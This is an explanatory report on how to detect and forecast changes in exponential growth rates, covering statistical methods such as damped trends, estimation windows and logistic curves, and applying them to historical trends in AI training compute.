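A random walk with drift can also appear to have a trend break. Its growth rate is constant, but its shocks accumulate, so two lines usually fit it much better than one. With 20 points on each side of a chosen date, the two fitted slopes typically differ by about five times the standard error used in an ordinary Chow test, so the test would falsely detect a break in most such series.

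In the invented series, a forecaster who concludes that the growth rate changed projects the recent rate, while one who believes the series is a random walk projects the eight-year average. After ten years, their forecasts differ by a factor of 5.6.

Casini and Perron describe tests for a change in slope that remain valid whether or not shocks accumulate. Harvey and colleagues combine a test on the levels with a test on the yearly changes. Perron and Yabu estimate how much of each shock persists, and treat shocks as fully permanent if the estimate is close to 100%. Casini and Perron consider the Perron–Yabu test more powerful overall. Either test is better than an ordinary Chow test for a forecaster who does not know whether shocks accumulate, but neither is very informative with only a dozen data points.

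### How long detection takes

The delay is easiest to calculate if the old slope is known exactly. Suppose quarterly readings have independent noise of 0.3 orders of magnitude and the growth rate changes by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The standard error of the new slope is

0.3 / √(sum of squared distances of the dates from their average)

With 12 quarterly readings, which take three years to collect, the sum is 8.9 and the standard error is 0.100. The change of 0.2 is then two standard errors, the usual threshold for significance. After two years, it is only about one standard error.

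Even after three years, the forecaster has only about a 50% chance of detecting the change, because the estimated slope is as likely to be below the true slope as above it. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) shows that a 90% chance requires a difference of about 3.3 standard errors. Here, that takes 17 readings, or more than four years.

Autocorrelation lengthens the time needed to detect a change, because each reading partly repeats the one before. Weatherhead and colleagues estimate that it multiplies this time by approximately [(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)]^(1/3), where φ is the correlation between neighbouring readings. With φ = 0.5, the factor is 1.44. The formula suits long records but exaggerates the effect in short ones, so the table uses an exact calculation, with the total noise kept at 0.3. The table also shows how far a forecast that continued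 the old line would be from the actual level by the time the change is detected.

| Correlation between neighbouring quarters | Wait for two standard errors | Forecast error by then | Wait for a 90% chance of detection | Forecast error by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 quarters | factor of 4 | 17 quarters | factor of 7 |
| 0.5 | 15 quarters | factor of 6 | 22 quarters | factor of 13 |
| 0.8 | 17 quarters | factor of 7 | 27 quarters | factor of 22 |

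These waits are calculated as if the forecaster already knew the correlation, which takes years to measure. Weatherhead and colleagues give an example from ozone monitoring in which detecting a trend should take about 14 years. If the correlation were estimated from only two years of monthly data, the 95% interval for that wait would run from 9 to 20 years.

The delay can be far longer if shocks accumulate. With quarterly shocks of 0.3 that never fade, the average growth rate would take 144 quarters, or 36 years, to differ from the old rate by two standard errors.

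The table understates the error in new forecasts. If the new rate lasts, every ten-year forecast made at the old rate before the change becomes significant will be wrong by two orders of magnitude. Starting each forecast from the latest reading removes the error that has already built up, but the slope is still wrong for the next ten years.

A larger change can be detected sooner, but it also makes the forecast error grow faster. If the growth rate changed by 0.4 instead of 0.2, the change would reach two standard errors after 1.9 years instead of three, but the forecast would by then be off by a factor of nearly 6 instead of 4.

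A forecaster who knows exactly when the rate changed, and that the level did not jump, needs only seven quarters to detect the change instead of 12. If the forecaster wrongly assumes that the level did not jump, however, the jump will look like a change in slope. Weatherhead and colleagues found that level shifts, such as those caused by replacing an instrument, can lengthen the time needed to detect a trend by 50% or more.

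In practice, the forecaster also has to estimate the old slope. With 20 earlier readings, this lengthens the wait by only about a quarter. With 12 earlier readings, the estimate of the old slope has a standard error of 0.100, so the difference between the slopes never quite reaches two standard errors, however many new readings arrive.

### Data that contain only new records

Some series include only record values, such as the fastest computer or the best AI model so far, so they have few data points. If there is no underlying progress and 100 releases all come from the same distribution, about five of them will set records on average. Steady progress produces more records, but most releases are still left out if they vary a lot in quality.

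The remaining points are all records, so they do not scatter evenly around a trend. A record is usually better than a typical release of its time. An unusually good record is harder to beat, so a gap often follows it, and the next record is likely to be unusually good too. The first release in a dataset counts as a record however poor it is, so the early points tend to be low relative to the later ones, which makes the fitted line too steep.

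The record can also rise because there are more attempts. Suppose the quality of releases in any year is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude. The best of 100 releases is then on average 0.29 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about two, above the best of 10. If the number of releases rises from 10 to 100 a year over three years, the record grows about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year faster, even if typical releases improve no faster than before.

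Slowdowns are harder to detect than accelerations because records arrive less often when progress is slower. If progress stops, new records soon almost cease, and a line fitted to the existing ones stays as steep as before. The time since the last record is therefore useful evidence. If records arrive at random every three months on average, a gap has a 14% chance of lasting at least six months and a 5% chance of lasting at least nine. Repeating the current record each month to fill the gaps does not solve the problem, because the repeated values are not independent readings.

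Releases also cluster when competitors respond to each other or share a new method. If 12 records over three years come in four groups of three, with the same error within each group, there are effectively only four independent readings. The usual formula treats all 12 as independent, which makes the standard error of the slope too small by a factor of 1.7.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested a method for detecting accelerations on simulated AI capability scores, focusing on models that set a new record. They fitted two line segments and counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope exceeded the first by a chosen ratio. With a moderate amount of noise, they detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. Increasing the noise from half that amount to four times that amount made detection take about four times as long.

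That is much faster than three years, but the method is much more lenient. When Ho and colleagues simulated data without an acceleration, they still found one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. At the average rate, if one period in ten contains a real acceleration and the method detects all of them, fewer than a quarter of its alarms will be correct. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations to investigate.

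### Past breaks and future ones

Finding a past break helps a forecaster choose which data to use, but it does not show when growth will change again. Estima's *Testing Stability Basics*, the documentation for a statistics program, similarly states that a rejection in a stability test means the original model is not stable, but does not show why or supply a better model.

Most series contain too few past breaks to predict how often breaks will occur in the future. Suppose a series has had one clear break in 15 years. If breaks occur at random at a constant average rate, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about one break every 600 years to one every 2.7 years. At those rates, the probability of at least one break in the next ten years ranges from 2% to 98%.

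Bayesian online detection does not avoid this problem, because the forecaster chooses the probability of a break beforehand. A probability of 1 in 40 each quarter implies a 64% chance of at least one break within ten years, while 1 in 200 implies 18%. A few years of data can show which setting detected the last break sooner, but they provide very little evidence about which probability is better for the next one.

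## Forecasting when the growth rate may change

Forecasters can rarely predict when the growth rate will next change, but several methods allow for a change. Some let the growth rate decline or drift over time, some give more weight to recent data, and others forecast a limit or the inputs that drive growth. Each replaces the assumption of a constant rate with another assumption that may also be wrong.

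### Damped trends

A damped trend assumes that growth weakens by the same proportion every year. If y is the latest value on the log scale, b is the current growth rate and φ is a damping factor between 0 and 1, then

forecast τ years ahead = y + b(φ + φ² + … + φ^τ)

A φ of 1 gives an ordinary log-linear projection, and a φ of 0 gives no growth. With any value in between, each year's step is smaller than the last, and the forecast approaches a limit of y + bφ/(1 − φ). Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, developed the method for data in ordinary units, but it works the same way on logarithms.

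The table applies it to a quantity that has been growing 4x a year:

| Damping factor φ | Growth in year 10 | Total growth over ten years | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4x | about 1,050,000-fold | none |
| 0.98 | 3.1x | about 249,000-fold | too high to matter |
| 0.9 | 1.6x | about 3,400-fold | about 262,000-fold |
| 0.8 | 1.2x | about 140-fold | 256-fold |

Lowering φ from 0.98 to 0.9 cuts the ten-year forecast by a factor of 74. The value of φ also depends on the length of a period, since a φ of 0.9 a month is equivalent to 0.28 a year. A value estimated from monthly sales therefore can't be used unchanged for a yearly series.

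Gardner and McKenzie, in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, interpret φ as a measure of the trend's persistence. Suppose that each year growth either continues at its old rate, with probability φ, or stops for good. The average of the possible futures on the log scale is then exactly the damped trend. With a φ of 0.9, growth has a 35% chance of lasting the full ten years. Few actual series would then follow the damped curve closely, because it averages futures in which growth stops early with futures in which it never slows.

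Damping towards zero growth is too pessimistic if similar quantities keep growing. A forecaster can instead damp the rate towards the group's average, which is a gradual form of shrinkage. If that average is 2x a year and φ is 0.9, the quantity initially growing 4x a year grows about 60,000-fold in ten years, compared with 3,400-fold with damping towards zero growth.

### What the forecasting competitions tested

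Most of the evidence for damping comes from the M-competitions, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues have run since the early 1980s. Forecasters apply their methods to the early part of many real series, and the organisers score the forecasts against the later data.

Gardner and McKenzie used the 1,001 series from the first competition, mostly company sales, industry sales and economic statistics. They compared damped trends with Holt's linear method, which updates its estimates of the level and the trend with each new reading and then adds the same amount every period. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the actual value:

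| Steps ahead | Linear trend | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 17.9 |
| 12 | 19.9 | 16.7 |
| 18 | 24.8 | 21.7 |
| All steps | 18.1 | 16.2 |

The median errors are much closer, at 8.8% for the linear trend and 8.4% for the damped one, so damping mainly helped by avoiding some very large errors. A step is a month, a quarter or a year, depending on the series. The 18-step forecasts are all monthly, so they cover only a year and a half, and the yearly forecasts stop at six years.

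In a smaller sample of 111 series, the two methods were about equally accurate on the 20 yearly series. Most of the yearly series had strong trends, and only about a fifth had a fitted φ below 1. The method damped the trend in more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series, whose trends were more erratic.

Damped trends had a similar overall advantage in the M4 competition of 2018, which covered 100,000 series. Their average error was 12.7%, compared with 13.8% for linear trends. Damping also helped with yearly data this time, reducing the error from 16.4% to 15.2%. M4 used a slightly different measure of percentage error, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from 1985. Its yearly forecasts again extended no more than six years ahead.

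Both of these comparisons leave out exponential trends. Gardner and McKenzie called an exponential trend "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting. In *Exponential smoothing with a damped multiplicative trend*, Taylor (2003) agreed that a linear trend is probably safer across a large batch of mixed series, even if more real series grow by a percentage than by a fixed amount. He proposed damping the percentage growth instead, which gives a damped trend on the log scale. This gave encouraging results on the monthly series from the third competition. In *Exponential smoothing*, a review of the field, Gardner (2005) called this approach the most important practical advance of the previous twenty years, though he was not a neutral judge because he had co-developed damped trends.

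The best comparison for longer forecasts is Rayer's work on American counties. After 20 years, the linear projections, which are in effect mildly damped, had smaller average errors than the exponential ones.

However, damping every trend is a mistake. One commercial system in the first competition did this, and Gardner and McKenzie found that its forecasts fell well below the data when a series had a strong trend. Farmer and Lafond's constant-rate forecasts of technology costs had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, which also suggests that heavy damping would have been wrong for most of those technologies. A damped trend is a sensible default for a large batch of erratic series, but the competitions provide almost no guidance on the right value of φ for a single fast-growing quantity over ten years.

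### How much old data to use

If the growth rate has already changed, discarding the data from before the break removes a bias but leaves fewer years from which to estimate the new rate. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that keeping some of the older data can reduce the total error.

Their result is simple for a random walk with drift. Suppose the rate changed by δ, a typical yearly shock is K, and the estimation window has v₁ yearly changes from before the break and v₂ from after it. The expected squared error in the estimated rate is

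(δ × v₁/(v₁ + v₂))² + K²/(v₁ + v₂)

The first term is the bias from mixing the old growth rate with the new one, and it rises as the window takes in more old data. The second is the variance from yearly shocks, which falls as the window lengthens. A τ-year forecast multiplies both terms by τ², so the best window is the same for a ten-year forecast as for a one-year forecast.

For example, growth was 4x a year until three years ago, and a typical yearly shock is 0.2 orders of magnitude. The table shows the typical error that a wrong rate causes in a ten-year forecast:

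| Years of old data included | Growth fell to 3x | Growth fell to 2x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | factor of 14 | factor of 14 |
| 2 | factor of 11 | factor of 32 |
| 5 | factor of 11 | factor of 102 |
| 10 | factor of 13 | factor of 240 |

Including two years of data from before the break improves the forecast slightly after the small break and worsens it considerably after the large one. Even one year of earlier data helps only if the change in the growth rate is no larger than about the size of a typical yearly shock. Pesaran and Timmermann add that earlier data are more useful when the series was less volatile before the break and when there are few readings from after it.

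In practice the forecaster has to estimate both the date and the size of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann tested several approaches on simulated series of 100 to 200 readings. A method that tried to calculate the ideal mix of old and new data did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break, because errors in the estimated break carried over into the calculation. The estimated dates could be well off. When a large break came at reading 75 of 100, the average estimate was reading 62.

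After large breaks, estimating the date of the break and using only later data worked well. After some small breaks, it was better to average the forecasts from data windows of many lengths, without estimating a date. When there was no break, this averaging increased the squared error by only two or three percent compared with using all the data.

Averaging over windows is probably the safest choice for a short series, where a break is hard to date. But these simulations tested only one-step-ahead forecasts and assumed no further break. Discarding data also makes forecasts less accurate when the rate has not changed, as Farmer and Lafond found when longer windows gave smaller errors for technology costs.

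### Correcting a forecast that has failed

After a bad miss, economic forecasters often keep their model and add the latest error to its future forecasts, which is called an intercept correction. If a quantity is 0.3 orders of magnitude above its fitted line, the forecaster raises the line by 0.3. The correction works if the level has shifted but the growth rate has not. If the miss was only noise, the correction carries that noise into every later forecast, and for a fixed trend line it doubles the variance of the error.

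Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, tested corrections on a model of British wages, prices and unemployment. They estimated the model on data up to 1979 and used it to forecast 1980 to early 1993, after a recession and a change of economic policy. The table gives the errors for wages in natural logs times 100, which are roughly percentages. A negative bias means the forecasts were too high. The total error combines the bias and the spread.

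| Method | Bias, 4 quarters ahead | Total error | Bias, 12 quarters ahead | Spread | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −3.6 | 5.2 | −8.9 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| Add the latest error | −0.9 | 4.5 | −3.2 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| Add the average of the last four errors | −1.3 | 3.2 | −4.1 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Simpler model of quarterly changes | −1.9 | 3.2 | −7.0 | 2.8 | 7.5 |

Adding the average of the last four errors to the wage equation reduced the total error by more than a third one year ahead, but barely helped three years ahead. Adding only the latest error made the three-year forecasts worse. The correction is applied again every quarter, so any noise in it accumulates. In a random walk with drift, the four-error correction amounts to projecting last year's growth rate indefinitely, which would be very risky over ten years.

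An intercept correction does not give the new growth rate after a trend break. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, propose a test for choosing a better response. After one large miss, the forecaster sets that observation aside and keeps the old trend. If the next forecast misses by more in the same direction, the forecaster checks whether a jump in level or a new slope explains both misses, then updates the model.

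Castle and colleagues simulated series with 80 readings before the break and forecast up to five steps ahead. Excluding the unusual reading and keeping the old slope did slightly worse than making no correction. Adding a new slope gave the best forecasts after one post-break reading if the break was large, and after two if it was moderate. When the trend had not changed, adding a slope made the forecasts slightly less accurate.

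Two readings are far fewer than the dozen or more needed in the earlier detection examples, because the moderate and large breaks in these simulations were larger relative to the noise. They moved the series by at least 1.5 times the noise at every step, while the yearly change in growth in the earlier examples moved it by only a sixth of the usual noise each quarter.

Castle and colleagues then applied the procedure to British consumer prices from 2021 to 2024. One set of forecasts of the price level, made using data up to April 2022, had a typical error of about 0.5% for more than a year, through the peak in inflation and the start of its fall. But they already knew how prices had moved when they designed the test. They also found four trend breaks in about three years, and the corrected forecasts were accurate only until the next break. The procedure therefore reduces the error caused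 by a past break but does little for a ten-year forecast.

### Letting the rate drift

The local linear trend, in which the growth rate μ follows a random walk, has two equations in its simplest form:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μₜ + nₜ

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + wₜ

Here nₜ is a shock to the level, with standard deviation K, and wₜ is a lasting change in the growth rate, with standard deviation q. If q is zero, the model becomes a random walk with drift.

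The model estimates the current rate as an average weighted towards recent years. If K is 0.10 orders of magnitude and q is 0.05, the latest year's growth eventually gets a weight of 39%, and the previous estimate gets the other 61%. Data from ten years ago then have almost no influence.

The central forecast is still a straight line on the log scale, because the rate is as likely to rise as to fall, but the interval around it is much wider. For a quantity growing 4x a year, the central forecast is about a million-fold growth in ten years, whether the rate is constant or drifts. If the rate is constant and estimated from 16 yearly changes, the 95% interval extends a factor of 6 in each direction. If the rate drifts as in the example, the interval extends a factor of about 230 in each direction, from roughly 4,500-fold to 240 million-fold growth.

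Most of this width comes from q, which is very hard to estimate from a short series. Statistical software often estimates q as exactly zero even when the rate drifts, which shrinks the interval to the constant-rate one. A forecaster with a dozen yearly readings should choose a plausible q from similar series and show how the interval changes with other values.

The competition results are also evidence against the model's central forecast. Gardner and McKenzie show that Holt's linear method is the best forecasting rule for a series whose trend wanders in much this way, but damping improved on it in the competitions. The paper *Why the damped trend works* explains that fitting a damped trend automatically selects from a range of models, from a random walk to a fixed trend. A forecaster can combine the two ideas by letting the growth rate drift while pulling it back towards a long-run average,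 which makes the interval widen more slowly.

### Saturating curves

No quantity can grow exponentially forever, and some have a fairly clear limit. A logistic curve rises almost exponentially at first, grows by its largest amount per year at half its ceiling, and then levels off:

xₜ = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate in natural logs, and t₀ is the time of the inflection point, when the quantity reaches L/2. The growth rate at any level x is r(1 − x/L), so the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth when the quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling.

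This makes the ceiling hard to estimate from early data. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and at first roughly double each year:

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 126 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

In year 7 the highest and lowest values differ by about 12%, which ordinary noise could easily hide. By year 15 they differ by a factor of 34. Forecasters can begin to identify the lower ceiling from the data only around year 10, when that series reaches its inflection point and much of the slowdown has already happened.

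American population provides a real example. In 1920 the biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the censuses from 1790 to 1910. They estimated that the inflection point had come in 1914 and that the population would level off at about 197 million. The table compares their curve with a log-linear projection of growth between 1900 and 1910, in millions of people:

| Year | Logistic curve | Constant rate | Census |
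|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 149 | 197 | 151 |
| 1960 | 159 | 239 | 179 |
| 2020 | 190 | about 750 | 331 |

The logistic forecast was accurate for 40 years, while the constant-rate projection was 30% too high by 1950. Birth rates then rose after the Second World War, and the population passed the logistic curve's ceiling in the late 1960s. By 2020 the population was 68% above that ceiling, but the logistic forecast was still closer than the constant-rate projection, which was too high by a factor of 2.3.

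A logistic curve is therefore most useful when the ceiling comes from outside the data, as with the number of homes that could own a refrigerator. Otherwise the forecaster should try several ceilings and report the range. Changing the type of curve does not solve the problem. A damped trend on the log scale, for example, is also a saturating curve (the Gompertz curve), and its limit depends just as heavily on the damping parameter φ, which early data barely determine.

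### Forecasting from inputs

Another approach is to forecast the things that produce the growth. The amount of computing a company can buy, for example, is its spending divided by the price of computing. On a log scale this becomes a subtraction, so

growth rate of computing = growth rate of spending − growth rate of price

Suppose a company's purchases have grown 4x a year because its spending has risen 2.5x a year and each dollar has bought 1.6x as much each year. The company now spends $10 million a year. Projecting 4x growth for another ten years, with both rates unchanged, implies spending of about $95 billion a year. A forecaster who looked only at total purchases might never notice this.

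If the company can afford no more than $10 billion a year, its spending reaches the limit after about seven and a half years. Growth then falls to 1.6x a year, and ten-year growth is about 110,000-fold instead of a million-fold. Forecasters can also get early information about a change in growth from its inputs, because large factories and power stations take years to build and their owners usually announce them in advance.

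The drawback is that each input needs its own growth assumption. In this example, the forecaster has to project spending, the spending limit and the price of computing, and any of these trends may change. If the errors in the two growth rates are independent, their variances add, so two rates that are each uncertain by 0.05 orders of magnitude a year make the total uncertain by 0.07 a year, or a factor of five after ten years. The inputs may also affect each other, because cheaper computing could lead the company to spend more. Projecting every input at its past rate reproduces the original log-linear forecast.

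Input-based forecasts were not much more accurate than constant-rate ones in either the Census Bureau's state projections or Lafond and colleagues' forecasts of technology costs from production. An input-based forecast is worth the extra work when the forecaster knows something about an input, such as a budget limit or a construction schedule, that the past trend does not reflect.

### Matching the method to the belief

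The choice of method depends on what the forecaster believes about the growth rate:

| Belief about growth | Suitable method | If the belief is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The rate will stay the same | Log-linear projection with a long estimation window | After a trend break, the log error grows every year and the interval is too narrow |
| Growth will gradually fade | Damped trend | If growth continues, the forecast is far too low: by a factor of about 310 after ten years at 4x a year with φ = 0.9 |
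| The rate changed recently and will now hold | Data from after the break, or an average over several windows | If nothing changed, the forecaster has thrown away useful data and the estimated rate is noisier |
| The level jumped but the rate is the same | Intercept correction | If the rate changed, the error keeps growing; if the miss was noise, the correction adds error |
| The rate drifts unpredictably | Local linear trend | If the rate is constant, the estimate follows noise and the interval is much too wide |
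| Growth will stop at a known limit | Logistic curve with a ceiling from outside the data | If the ceiling is too low, the forecast levels off too soon; if it is too high, the forecast misses the slowdown |
| An identifiable input will run short | Input-based forecast | If the limit is wrong, so are the date and size of the slowdown, and errors in the other inputs add to the total |

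## Changes in the growth rate of AI training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. A forecast made in 2010 by extending the past trend at a constant rate would have been too low by a factor of about 100,000 by 2022. One made in 2018 by extending the latest trend would have been too high by a factor of about 100 within five years.

### The break around 2010

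In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) fitted log-linear trends to the training compute of 121 notable machine-learning systems from 1952 to 2022. Training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months before about 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and every 4 to 9 months after that. Both ranges are 95% intervals, and the earlier one is based on only 19 systems spread over nearly six decades.

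The date of the break is uncertain because the data show no jump. Many people date the deep-learning era from 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a prominent image-recognition contest. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010, because by then researchers commonly trained large models on graphics chips and a few deep networks already performed very well. They chose the date from the history of the field rather than estimating it statistically, so their intervals don't account for error in the date. Moving the break to 2012 lengthens the later doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months.

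The date has a larger effect on the size of a forecast error. Suppose a forecaster in 2010 projected that training compute would keep doubling every 21 months, and it then doubled every 6 months. The first row of the table shows the result by 2022, and each of the other rows changes one assumption:

| Assumption | Projected growth, 2010–2022 | Actual growth | Forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
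| 21 months, then 6 months from 2010 | 116-fold | 17 million-fold | 145,000 |
| The rate changes in 2012 | 116-fold | 2.3 million-fold | 20,000 |
| The old doubling time is 17 months | 355-fold | 17 million-fold | 47,000 |
| The new doubling time is 9 months | 116-fold | 66,000-fold | 565 |

The log error in the first row is +5.2. A better estimate of the old growth rate would hardly have reduced this error, since even the fastest rate in the interval gives a forecast 47,000 times too low.

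The change in growth rate was fairly clear by 2016. Sevilla and colleagues' 20 systems from 2010 to 2016 give a doubling time of 3.9 to 8.5 months, well below the range for the earlier trend. But by then, the earlier trend line already underestimated training compute by a factor of about 380.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months (11.5x a year). The estimate came from just 15 systems.

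Later measurements gave a much lower rate. In May 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, recommended 4x to 5x a year as a summary of recent growth. If the actual rate is 4.5x, a five-year projection at 11.5x is about 110 times too high, a log error of −2.0, and a ten-year projection is about 12,000 times too high.

The 110-fold error comes from treating the measured rate as a long-range forecast, which OpenAI did not do. It argued that the trend could last several more years if companies had enough economic incentive, and called it "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". It also wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, and that costs and physics would eventually limit it. In a later addendum, it said it was very uncertain about future compute use.

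However, OpenAI underestimated how soon hardware spending could limit growth. It estimated that the largest runs used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars, compared with a world hardware budget of $1 trillion a year, and concluded that absolute limits were far away. Suppose that the hardware cost $5 million and that chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, the historical rate given in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Compute growth of 11.5x a year would then require hardware spending to grow 8.9x a year. One training run would need the whole $1 trillion after about five and a half years, unless developers also trained for longer.

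Some people foresaw this. In July 2018, two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, using only the trend and a rough idea of budgets, that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable.

### Why the 2018 rate did not last

OpenAI seems to have measured the growth of that period fairly accurately. Sevilla and colleagues examined 31 systems from almost the same years, September 2012 to December 2017, and found a doubling time of 3.7 months. The problem was that part of this growth was temporary.

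"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" (2022) favors a level shift as the explanation for the apparent acceleration. From late 2015, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, a few large companies began to train models with roughly 100 times more compute than the existing trend implied. Compute for ordinary models kept doubling about every six months. Fitting a single trend line to both groups makes the jump look like faster growth.

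A jump of this size is enough to explain the error. If growth is steady apart from a lasting jump in September 2015, each order of magnitude in the jump raises the slope of a line fitted to data from September 2012 to December 2017 by about 0.28 orders of magnitude a year. A jump of one and a half orders of magnitude would make a true rate of 4.5x a year look like 11.5x.

The jump reflected companies' greater willingness to spend, but they could not keep increasing their spending at the same pace. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and $4.6 million for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. GPT-3 still used about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but if compute had doubled every 3.4 months between the two, it would have grown more than 500-fold.

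The choice of systems made the problem worse. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* noted that OpenAI's data described only the best-resourced projects. Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting trends to record-setting systems because a few outliers can dominate the result. For example, Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of models that were among the ten largest at release found growth of 4.2x a year after 2018 when AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master were excluded, and 3.3x when they were included. Projections made at those two rates differ by a factor of 11 after ten years.

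The next estimate of the growth rate was too low. Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data in 2021 and argued that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Projecting a two-year doubling time from GPT-3 in May 2020 would have put the largest model of March 2023 at about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 25 times as much.

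The level-shift explanation is plausible but not certain. Sevilla and colleagues were not confident that the large models formed a separate group, and Epoch AI later preferred to describe the change as a trend break around 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Epoch AI suggested that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could scale them up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Without the two AlphaGo systems, a line with one change in slope has a BIC of 201.5, and a line that may also jump has a BIC of 203.2. Both are far better than the straight line's 222.4, but they are close to each other. Estimated recent growth is 4.2x a year with the first model and 4.8x with the second, which compounds to about a fourfold difference over ten years.

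### How well 4x to 5x a year has held up

Epoch AI checked its estimate that training compute grows 4x to 5x a year by projecting forward from GPT-3. Growth of 4x a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. The two models were trained with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The projections match these estimates closely, but this is not an independent test, because Epoch AI derived the growth rate from data that included both models.

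A proper hindcast uses only data from before GPT-3. Epoch AI reports that until then, training compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models in general and 6.9x a year for the largest ones. Projected from GPT-3 to the date of GPT-4, the first rate gives a forecast about 2.6 times too low, and the second gives one about 3.3 times too high. These errors are respectable for a projection of less than three years, but after ten years the two forecasts would differ by a factor of about 2,000, so the choice of which models to count would matter more than almost anything else.

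The rate was also consistent with a later model. Projecting forward from Gemini Ultra at Epoch AI's rate of 4x to 5x per year gives between 4.5 × 10²⁶ and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest model of July 2025. xAI released Grok 4 that month, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One model, barely a year beyond the data, is weak evidence about a ten-year forecast.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Earlier that year, Epoch AI gave a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Even if the growth rate stays constant, projections from the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of 58 after ten years.

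### What the latest models reveal

The headline rate depends heavily on older models. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that it had limited data for closed frontier models after early 2025, since developers rarely disclose their compute use. In July 2026 the largest training run it knew of was still Grok 4, by then a year old. At a growth rate of 5x a year, a much larger model should have followed, and one may exist whose compute has not been disclosed. The year without a new record is therefore weaker evidence of a slowdown than it would be if every developer published its figures.

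The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* guesses that a leading closed model of 2026 used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and that a 2028 model will use 2 × 10²⁸, or growth of about 4x a year. These are informal guesses by one author, and there are no reliable public estimates for the closed models of 2026.

Some forecasts are hard to score because developers don't always disclose training compute. Epoch AI counts Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP. It projected that about 30 notable models would pass that threshold by the start of 2027. If the public count falls short, either growth slowed or developers did not disclose their figures.

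Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier the same year, although the exact amounts are uncertain. Every previous GPT model had used more training compute than the one before it.

The reason was that developers changed how they train models. Pre-training teaches a model to predict large amounts of text, and post-training improves its behaviour and problem-solving. Most developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. In late 2024, new post-training methods for "reasoning" models let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. Epoch AI illustrates this by comparing $200 million of pre-training with $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the new post-training. OpenAI applied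 the new methods to a smaller model, probably because it lacked the time and data to use them at the scale of GPT-4.5.

According to Epoch AI, most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 5x a year would have given a 56-fold increase. The 5x trend describes the models with the most compute, which were often not the best ones. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives Grok 4 as an example. xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

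Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary. Developers were increasing post-training compute by about 10x every four months, and at that pace it would soon make up a large part of the training budget. Further growth would then require larger training runs, so Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but outsiders cannot check the forecast because there is no public estimate of the model's training compute.

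### Training runs, laboratories and the industry

A laboratory can do a smaller training run without having less computing power. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 covers only the final run that produced each model. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for less than half of such spending at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

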